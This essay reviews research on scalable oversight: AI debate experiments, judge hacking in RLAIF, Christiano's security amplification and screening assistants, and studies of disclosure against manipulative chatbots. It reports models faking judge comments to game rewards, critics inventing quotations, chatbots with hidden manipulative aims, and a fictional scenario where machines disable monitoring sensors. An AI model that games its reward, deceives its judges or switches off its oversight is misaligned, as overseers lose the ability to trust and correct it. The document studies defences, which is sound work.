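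Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetorical tricks can win a debate. They used AI to write 68 debates about detective stories, in which one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In 64 of the debates, one side used a trick: a misleading early framing, logical fallacies, needless jargon or extra length. Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned a bonus for choosing the correct side.

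The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Extra length had the largest estimated effect, 11.1 points, although none of the four effects was statistically clear by itself. Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the trick swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may matter less. But a debater trained on human verdicts could find more effective tricks. Both sides would then presumably use them, and the effects might partly cancel out.

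### What training does to an AI judge

The debaters in these two experiments had not been trained on their judges' verdicts. Such training can reward judge hacking, which means winning by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports that judge hacking can happen without an opponent, in models trained on their own judgments.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether an opponent helps. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which uses an AI's ratings in place of people's. The researchers trained a Gemini model on difficult mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. They used the correct answers only to measure the results, except in one comparison run.

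At first Alice worked alone, and the judge decided whether her answer was right. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to add comments that pretended to be from the judge or a critic, and about 90% of her solutions contained them 30% of the way through training. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In the debate version, Bob criticised each solution before the judge voted eight times. If six votes went to Alice, she scored 0.75 and Bob scored 0.25. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer than when Alice worked alone, and her accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6%. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The improvement is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of falling, which is valuable where nobody knows the right answers because developers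 can't tell when to stop training.

The results depended on word limits. In early runs without them, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long text. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to judge hacking, or winning by exploiting the judge's biases, unless developers restrict the players. Limits of up to 150 words on critiques and rebuttals prevented judge hacking, although at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated.

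A word limit also makes it harder to explain a subtle error. In 150 words, Bob can say that step 3 divides by zero, but he may not have room to explain why a familiar theorem doesn't apply to an unusual case. It's also unclear whether the same limit would suit a human judge. Shorter messages made AI less persuasive in the chat experiments, but those experiments didn't measure whether people's judgments became more accurate.

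Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Bob then mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claiming that she had misread the question, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply restored much of the judge's lost accuracy, though she also resorted to writing in capital letters and making accusations.

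Another test bears on whether lies are harder to defend than to refute. Bob learned to classify solutions well when Kenton and colleagues rewarded him for doing so correctly, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. A critic may therefore know that an answer is wrong and still fail to persuade the judge.

They also tried instructing both players to mislead the weakened judge. Training overrode Alice's instructions, and her accuracy reached roughly its usual peak, but Bob kept inventing errors. This is somewhat reassuring about harmful debaters, but a model may abandon an instruction that lowers its reward much more readily than it would abandon an aim of its own. Kenton and colleagues also call the test relatively mild.

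### A judge who checks

A critic can also be useful without being trained on the judge's verdicts. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a stronger model solve programming problems or logic puzzles and a weaker model judge whether each answer was correct. They compared debates, in which a critic could agree or disagree with the answer, with a version in which only the solver argued.

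They scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies correct and incorrect answers. They also examined a sample of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judge had checked the answer for itself. The table gives a range for each checking rate because they ran each format with and without follow-up speeches.

| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
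|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 98–100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 61–67% | 25–53% |

Debate helped three of the five pairs of critic and judge, reducing the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those three, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised what the critic said.

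Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the 14-point gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. The explanation is still plausible, and the checking rates show that adding a critic can make a judge check less. A human reviewer who knows that another AI has already looked for flaws may be tempted to do the same.

Rebuttals added almost nothing. Where debate helped, judges reached the same verdict in 94–99% of cases whether or not they saw anything after the critic's first message. A developer who wants a verdict on finished work could therefore ask for one independent critique instead of a full debate.

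Debate's advantage may not last as models improve. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) compared four oversight games and found that debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between overseer and AI. But success in all four games declined as the AI became stronger.

### Leading the judge to a mistake

A judge who is nearly always right can still rule for the liar in every debate. Suppose the judge in the prime-counting debate is right about every number up to 100 except 91, which the judge thinks is prime. Alice can claim there are 26 primes up to 100 and count the extra one in whichever range contains 91. Bob will correctly trace the error to 91, but the judge will rule for Alice.

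In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at AISI, argues that debaters can steer a debate towards the judge's blind spots. He proposes juries as a partial remedy. If each juror has a 70% chance of being right and their errors are independent, the majority verdict is right 78% of the time with three jurors and 87% with seven. But if a question misleads most people, so that each juror has only a 30% chance of being right, those figures fall to 22% and 13%. Adding jurors then makes the verdict less likely to be right, and a dishonest debater would look for such questions.

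Voting produced gains in Carro and colleagues' experiment, but the debaters there defended assigned statements. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether voting would still help if debaters could choose questions that most people get wrong. Carro and colleagues cite a paper on judge hacking by Voudouris, Witte and Akata that stresses the importance of testing this worst case.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) suggests a way to allow for a judge who is wrong on a small share of questions, when nobody knows which ones. Bob may overrule the judge on a limited fraction of questions, and Alice wins only if her argument survives. If the limit is 1% of the numbers up to 100, Bob can overrule the judge on one number. He can defeat the lie by overruling the judge on whether 91 is prime. But if Alice honestly says there are exactly 25 primes, he can defeat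 her too, by overruling the judge's correct view that 89 is prime. She could still win with a looser claim, such as that there are at least 20.

The researcher Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose the limit when there are no known answers to check people's answers against. Irving replied that larger teams of experts with more time could sometimes provide better answers. When they couldn't, he suggested, developers could raise the limit until debate stopped making progress and then lower it slightly. He admitted that this method sets the limit by usefulness rather than safety. He also warned that debaters may concentrate on strange questions that people rarely face, so a low error rate on ordinary questions may mean little.

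A dishonest debater can also exploit long arguments. The research agenda in UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* describes earlier experiments in which human debaters could win dishonestly by using ambiguous language or building arguments whose flaws were hard to find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) offers a theoretical answer to the problem of hard-to-find flaws. One AI breaks a claim into smaller ones, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. In its agenda, AISI notes that nobody had tested this version in practice and asks researchers to try it with people.

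### What the judge's verdict is worth

A persuasive AI would make every scheme with a human judge fail only if a dishonest debater won at least as often as an equally capable honest one under every set of rules. The experiments with human judges don't support that, since debate improved people's accuracy and the tricks moved verdicts by less than nine points on average. But none of those debaters had trained on human verdicts, and Alice's impersonations show how thoroughly a debater trained on verdicts can exploit a weakness in an AI judge.

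Suppose a panel that votes after a debate correctly judges 65% of good plans and 65% of bad ones. If 30% of all plans are good, a plan the panel approves has a 44% chance of being good. Approval is therefore some evidence that a plan is good, but it is too weak to justify releasing a dangerous system. AISI's safety case is similarly limited to uses that can tolerate some errors.

A debate may be more useful for showing reviewers where to look than for producing a verdict. If Bob says that a password is on line 40, an engineer can open the file, and nothing Alice writes will change what is there. Many objections to a plan for controlling a successor are harder to check because they concern what the successor will do once it is running.

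## Messages screened by another AI or broken into small pieces

A judge in a debate reads everything both AIs write, so one persuasive enough message could manipulate the judge before the opponent exposes it. Christiano has proposed two ways to protect people who use a powerful model's text. Many people could each handle a small piece of the text, or an equally capable AI assistant could read it first and warn the reader about its likely effects.

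### Splitting the text

Christiano calls the first idea security amplification. He imagines people who answer questions by text and are nearly always honest and helpful. An attack is a series of messages that makes one of them stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the project. Showing the same argument to ten copies of that person would not help, because it would persuade all ten. He therefore wants to combine people into a group that is harder to attack than any of its members.

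1. Let kᴬ be the complexity of the simplest attack that works on one person.
2. Suppose people can keep splitting every question into simpler ones until they reach basic questions, and that all the basic questions are simpler than kᴬ.
3. Then nobody has to consider anything complex enough to be an attack.
4. The simplest attack on the group should therefore be more complex than kᴬ.
5. A group built out of such groups should be harder still to attack, and after enough repetitions no AI could find an attack that works.

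Suppose, for simplicity, that a message's complexity is just its length, and that the shortest message that could talk a careful reviewer into approving a bad plan is 200 words long. A model writes a 10,000-word plan, and a program cuts it into 200 pieces of 50 words. Each of 200 people reads one piece and answers a narrow question about it in ten words. Forty more people each read five of those answers and reply in ten words. Eight people split the forty replies among themselves and reply in the same way, two people split those eight replies, and one person reads the final two. The model can put its 200-word attack anywhere in the plan, but none of these 251 people reads more than 50 words that the model wrote or influenced.

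A 50-word limit protects readers only if no attack fits into 50 words, and nobody knows whether that is true. Yudkowsky thought he had a decent chance of winning the version of the box game that allows the AI one sentence.

Christiano measures a question's complexity by how rarely it would come up. He imagines a well-meaning person choosing questions at random and defines k(Q) = −log µ(Q), where µ(Q) is the probability that this person produces the question Q. With logarithms to base 2, a question that comes up about once in a million tries has a complexity of 20 bits. "When did this happen?" is simple because it comes up while answering many larger questions. Christiano was sure the definition would need improving.

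An advantage of this measure is that people can search for attacks directly. Ten people who each write a question every 30 seconds produce about two million a year. Christiano guessed that people looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as by chance, so a small team could test whether 100 million random questions are likely to contain one. He felt fairly safe assuming that they don't, but fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰ questions. Those figures are equivalent to about 27 and 100 bits, which leaves a very wide range for kᴬ.

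### Putting the answers together

Harm can still arise when the group combines its answers. Suppose one reader reports that the monitoring program takes its settings from a shared folder, and another reports that the successor tidies that folder every night. Both reports are accurate and neither is alarming. Together they show that the successor could switch off its own monitoring, but nobody will notice unless someone considers both. A model that knows how its plan will be split can put the two facts in widely separated pieces.

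Honest answers can also add up to a bad decision. In one of Christiano's examples, a group asks what the user wants and then asks which behaviour would best achieve it. If the first answer is "finish the safety tests by Friday", the people who receive the second question may suggest skipping the slow tests. Christiano would prefer the group to ask what it should do given its best guess about the user's wishes, since a sensible answer might be to check with the user.

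Yudkowsky makes a general version of this objection in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. He borrows the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows only English follows written rules for handling Chinese characters. The room may understand Chinese even though the person inside does not. Similarly, a large group might carry out a plan that none of its members understands, and their good intentions would have no effect on it. Christiano replied that bad aims come from particular kinds of optimisation, which he hoped to avoid when combining people, but he agreed that well-meaning members could still collectively carry out a harmful search. He thought the real disagreement was about how far people can split up mental work, and wanted to settle it by experiment.

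In meta-execution, the splitting method he had proposed, people work on a tree of linked messages and see only the parts they open. Someone might have to decide whether [1] follows from [2] and [3], where each number stands for text they haven't read. This could protect a group from a phrase that disables anyone who reads it, because the group could work out what a sentence means without any one person reading all its words.

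Meta-execution is less promising against a persuasive argument, because somebody has to judge whether the argument is sound. Christiano hoped people could review a record of how they had judged it and notice if they should not have been convinced. But an attacker might find an argument that still seems sound at every review, and Christiano wasn't sure anyone would then have grounds for calling it wrong.

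Splitting messages also makes the group less capable. If no translator sees a whole sentence, the translation gets worse, and with enough splitting the group may only be able to recommend a dictionary. Wei Dai, who had suggested the translation example, argued that people also need to see a whole request to understand what someone wants, and can't fully explain how they understand it. He expected a group that sees only small pieces to take instructions too literally.

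Christiano first published the proposal in 2016. He later added a note saying that the basic approach still seemed plausible but that meta-execution clearly could not work on its own. Security amplification is therefore a reason to think that people might be able to safely interact with a very persuasive AI, but it isn't yet a method developers could use.

### An assistant that reads first

The idea of a screening assistant comes from a discussion of *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, a piece of fiction Christiano posted in 2021. Wei Dai asked how people in such a world would avoid hostile persuasion without retreating into a bubble of trusted people and AIs.

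Christiano answered that he would ignore most messages from strangers, and that automated systems would read the rest before he did and tell him what effect each was meant to have. Senders might also have to leave a deposit, which they would lose if he later decided that their message had harmed him. With a $1,000 deposit and a 5% chance of discovery, an attack would cost its sender $50 on average. Most of the exchange was about screening, but he considered it the smaller part of the defence.

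He argues for screening because he thinks recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as writing one. Suppose an AI drafts 1,000 messages in favour of a bad plan and sends the one it rates most likely to win approval, at 60%. An equally capable assistant will also rate it at about 60% and can warn the reader. In the 2025 experiments on political persuasion, a model picked the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies. The listener could have used the same model to learn that the reply was unusually persuasive.

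But a message can be persuasive because it is right, so the assistant also has to judge whether the reader would, on reflection, approve of the way it persuades them. Christiano's remedies fit cases where the answer is fairly clear. If a message would lead the reader to a false conclusion, the assistant explains the possible error. If it contains a threat, the assistant helps the reader stick to their own policy on threats.

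Wei Dai had in mind a different attack, in which an AI holds what looks like an ordinary conversation about philosophy or how people should live, but chooses each remark to lead the reader to a particular conclusion. The reader and the assistant may both be unable to tell whether that conclusion is an insight or an error, because nobody knows which kinds of reasoning reliably lead to the truth in philosophy, including ethics.

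He also considered an assistant that looks for remarks the sender would not naturally make. He thought this could punish people for honestly changing their minds. If he reached an unexpected moral view and wanted to discuss it with Christiano, his own AI might warn him that Christiano's AI would grow suspicious and might block him. Moral progress would then depend on what the filters let through, and people who wanted to improve the filters might not be able to convince one another that they were sincere.

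Christiano replied that he had been thinking of people going about their ordinary business rather than trying to settle hard moral questions together. For those questions, he suggested that people tell their AIs not to treat untrusted messages as evidence about what is good, and that they put off most moral debate until the dangerous period is over. He worried that people would keep arguing online anyway and tell their AIs not to protect them.

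Christiano also thought an assistant might detect Wei Dai's attack after a while. Suppose the attacker thinks of several natural remarks each time and sends the one that pushes the reader furthest towards a conclusion. If natural remarks push each way equally often, ten in a row towards that conclusion would happen by chance about once in 1,000 conversations. But if the conclusion is correct, an honest friend's remarks might also mostly point towards it. Christiano accepted that an assistant might not be able to tell the attacker from the friend, because it doesn't see the remarks the attacker discarded. He thought this could happen only when the right answer depends on something other people know and the reader and assistant don't, or when the reader has a reason to defer to other people.

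Christiano therefore conceded that his claim is less clear when people can't tell manipulation from honest discussion. He also thought civilisation might fail to cope with the problem as a whole, although he didn't consider it especially hard in principle. Wei Dai sympathised with Christiano's wish to let people decide their own future and didn't dispute his remedies for false claims and threats, but he was worried about other attacks.

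Most questions a developer asks an evaluator to judge fall between these cases. Whether a successor can edit a settings file is a factual question, and an assistant could point out the relevant line. Judging whether a safety argument considers the right risks is much closer to philosophy.

### The limit on persuading a careful reader

Christiano supported his position with a simple case in which the assistant knows everything the attacker knows and allows for the fact that the attacker chose the message. A basic property of probability then implies that the attacker cannot predict which way the message will move the assistant's conclusions.

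Suppose a reader gives a plan a 30% chance of being good, knows how its author chooses messages, and revises that figure by Bayes' rule. After a message m, the reader's belief is P(good | m). To find the average belief after reading, multiply each such belief by the probability of receiving that message and add up the results:

Σ P(m) × P(good | m) = Σ P(good and m) = P(good) = 30%.

Some messages raise the belief and others lower it, but the average stays at 30%. A reader who expected a report to raise their belief to 40% on average should already be at 40%.

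*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that a persuader can still influence what such a reader does. In its example, a judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible chooses how to investigate, but he must report the result honestly, and the judge knows which method he chose.

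With 100 defendants, a perfect investigation would lead to 30 convictions. The prosecutor can get more with an investigation that reports "guilty" for all 30 guilty people and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of the 60 "guilty" reports are then correct, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so she convicts 60 people although she knows that only 30 are guilty. In the other 40 cases she is certain of innocence. Her average belief in guilt is still 30%, since it is 50% in 60 of the cases and zero in the rest. She reaches the right verdict in 70 cases, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without an investigation.

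The prosecutor cannot get more than 60 convictions. If the judge convicts a share q of defendants and needs to be at least t sure each time, her average belief is at least q × t. That average has to equal 0.3, so q can be at most 0.3/t.

| How sure the judge must be | Most convictions per 100 defendants | Innocent people convicted |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 30 |
| 75% | 40 | 10 |
| 90% | 33.3 | 3.3 |
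| 99% | 30.3 | 0.3 |

Evaluators who reason well and know how the model chooses its messages could protect themselves by demanding more certainty. If 30% of plans were good and they approved a plan only when they were 99% sure of it, even the best possible persuader would win approval for only about 30 plans in 100, nearly all of them good. Under unbounded persuasion, the model could win approval for all 100. Better arguments alone could not have this effect, so unbounded persuasion is possible only if readers reason badly or don't know how the model chooses its messages.

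Real readers don't meet most of the conditions. They make mistakes with probabilities, and in philosophy they may not even be able to list the possibilities they should compare.

Readers may also misjudge how many plans are good to begin with. Suppose a reader thinks 60% of plans are good when only 30% are. Evidence just strong enough to make this reader 99% sure that a plan is good should make a better-informed reader about 97% sure, so more than three times as many bad plans get through as the reader expects. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that both sides start with the same beliefs. Alonso and Câmara's *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* studies what happens when they don't. In one example, a politician designs a policy trial in the hope that its results will make a bureaucrat work harder. If the two start with the same beliefs, no trial can raise the bureaucrat's effort on average.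 That result need not hold when their beliefs differ, because a politician who is more confident than the bureaucrat that the policy works can expect a conclusive trial to raise the bureaucrat's opinion of it.

The prosecutor also has to report honestly, while a model can invent an experiment. Lying works very well on a judge who believes the prosecutor, but it gains nothing if she knows he would say "guilty" whatever he found, because she then learns nothing from the word and acquits. Kamenica and Gentzkow also rule out bribes and threats, so their limit would not protect an employee from blackmail by an AI.

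### Telling people how the messages are chosen

Developers can change the reader's knowledge of how the model chooses its messages more easily than they can change the other conditions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested the effect of this knowledge on 1,500 British adults, who talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy. Without any disclosure, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100. With a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated, it rose by 13.1 points, probably because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. Support rose by only 6.3 points in a third group, which also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the side it would take and the order to hide its aim.

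Knowing the chatbot's instructions halved the effect. But if support for a policy behaves like a probability, a perfectly careful reader would not have moved in a predictable direction at all. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose issues on which an earlier experiment had found people fairly easy to persuade. They warn that the disclosure may lose its effect as people get used to it, and that whoever runs the chatbot could lie about its purpose.

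Even a vague warning may help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that telling people AI models may have motives to persuade or manipulate cut political persuasion by about half. The warning had no significant effect on people's general trust in generative AI.

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tried something closer to Christiano's assistant. They had 488 Americans ask for advice from a chatbot with a hidden harmful aim, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. After the chatbot's third reply, about half of the participants saw a warning that it might be manipulative, along with tags on the replies that used a manipulative tactic. They could open a tagged reply to see the manipulative phrase and the aim it might serve. The beliefs of participants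 who saw the warnings moved 78% less towards the chatbot's aim than those of participants who didn't.

The tags were reliable because the manipulating chatbot supplied them. Before each reply, it had to record any tactic and hidden aim it was about to use, and the interface showed this to the participant. A real attacker would not disclose its tactics this way. When the researchers asked a language model to identify the tactics from the text alone, it agreed with two human annotators hardly more often than chance, scoring between 0.01 and 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

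This counts somewhat against the claim that recognising manipulation is about as easy as producing it, since the chatbot produced it easily. But the two annotators agreed only moderately with each other, with agreement scores between 0.35 and 0.49, so there was no clear right answer for the model to find. Christiano wants the assistant to predict what a message will make someone do, which is also a different task from naming a tactic. A developer could test those predictions against the results of the large persuasion experiments.

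### Trusting the assistant

If the assistant is as capable as the model it screens, it could also be as persuasive. A reader who is afraid to read the model's plan has the same reason to be afraid to read the assistant's critique of it. The developer could limit the assistant to a few fixed answers, as with the short-list oracle, or have an opposing AI check its warnings, as in debate.

An assistant that can only pass or block messages still has a good deal of influence. If 20 people write to a reviewer about a plan, the assistant could pass the ten messages that support the plan and block the ten that criticise it. The reviewer would read only honest messages from real people and still get a badly distorted picture. To prevent this, someone would have to look at a sample of the blocked messages, including some that the assistant labelled dangerous.

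Christiano's story shows where this regress could lead. People no longer understand what their automated factories do, and they can find out whether one is making ordinary goods or weapons only by asking another AI. That AI has come to make whatever judgments keep trouble from being reported. When people train more suspicious auditors, the auditors always report a problem but can never demonstrate it in a way people understand. Eventually the machines disable the sensors, and nobody gets a warning. Christiano wrote the story to explore a world where alignment is harder than he expects, not as a forecast.

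A more immediate problem is that developers who want to screen their own model's work need a second AI that is equally capable and that they have better reason to trust. A copy of the model might share its hidden aims. An older, weaker model may be easier to trust, but Christiano's argument assumes equal skill. If the developers had an equally capable AI that they trusted completely, they could ask it to write the plan instead.

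Screening is still worth trying, because an assistant only has to be trustworthy at one fairly narrow task, which developers can test. They could mix ordinary messages with ones that had measurably misled people in experiments, and count how many of each the assistant flagged. If it flagged 95 of 100 misleading messages and 5 of 100 ordinary ones, they would know roughly how far to rely on it against attacks of that kind, but not against messages more subtle than any they could produce.
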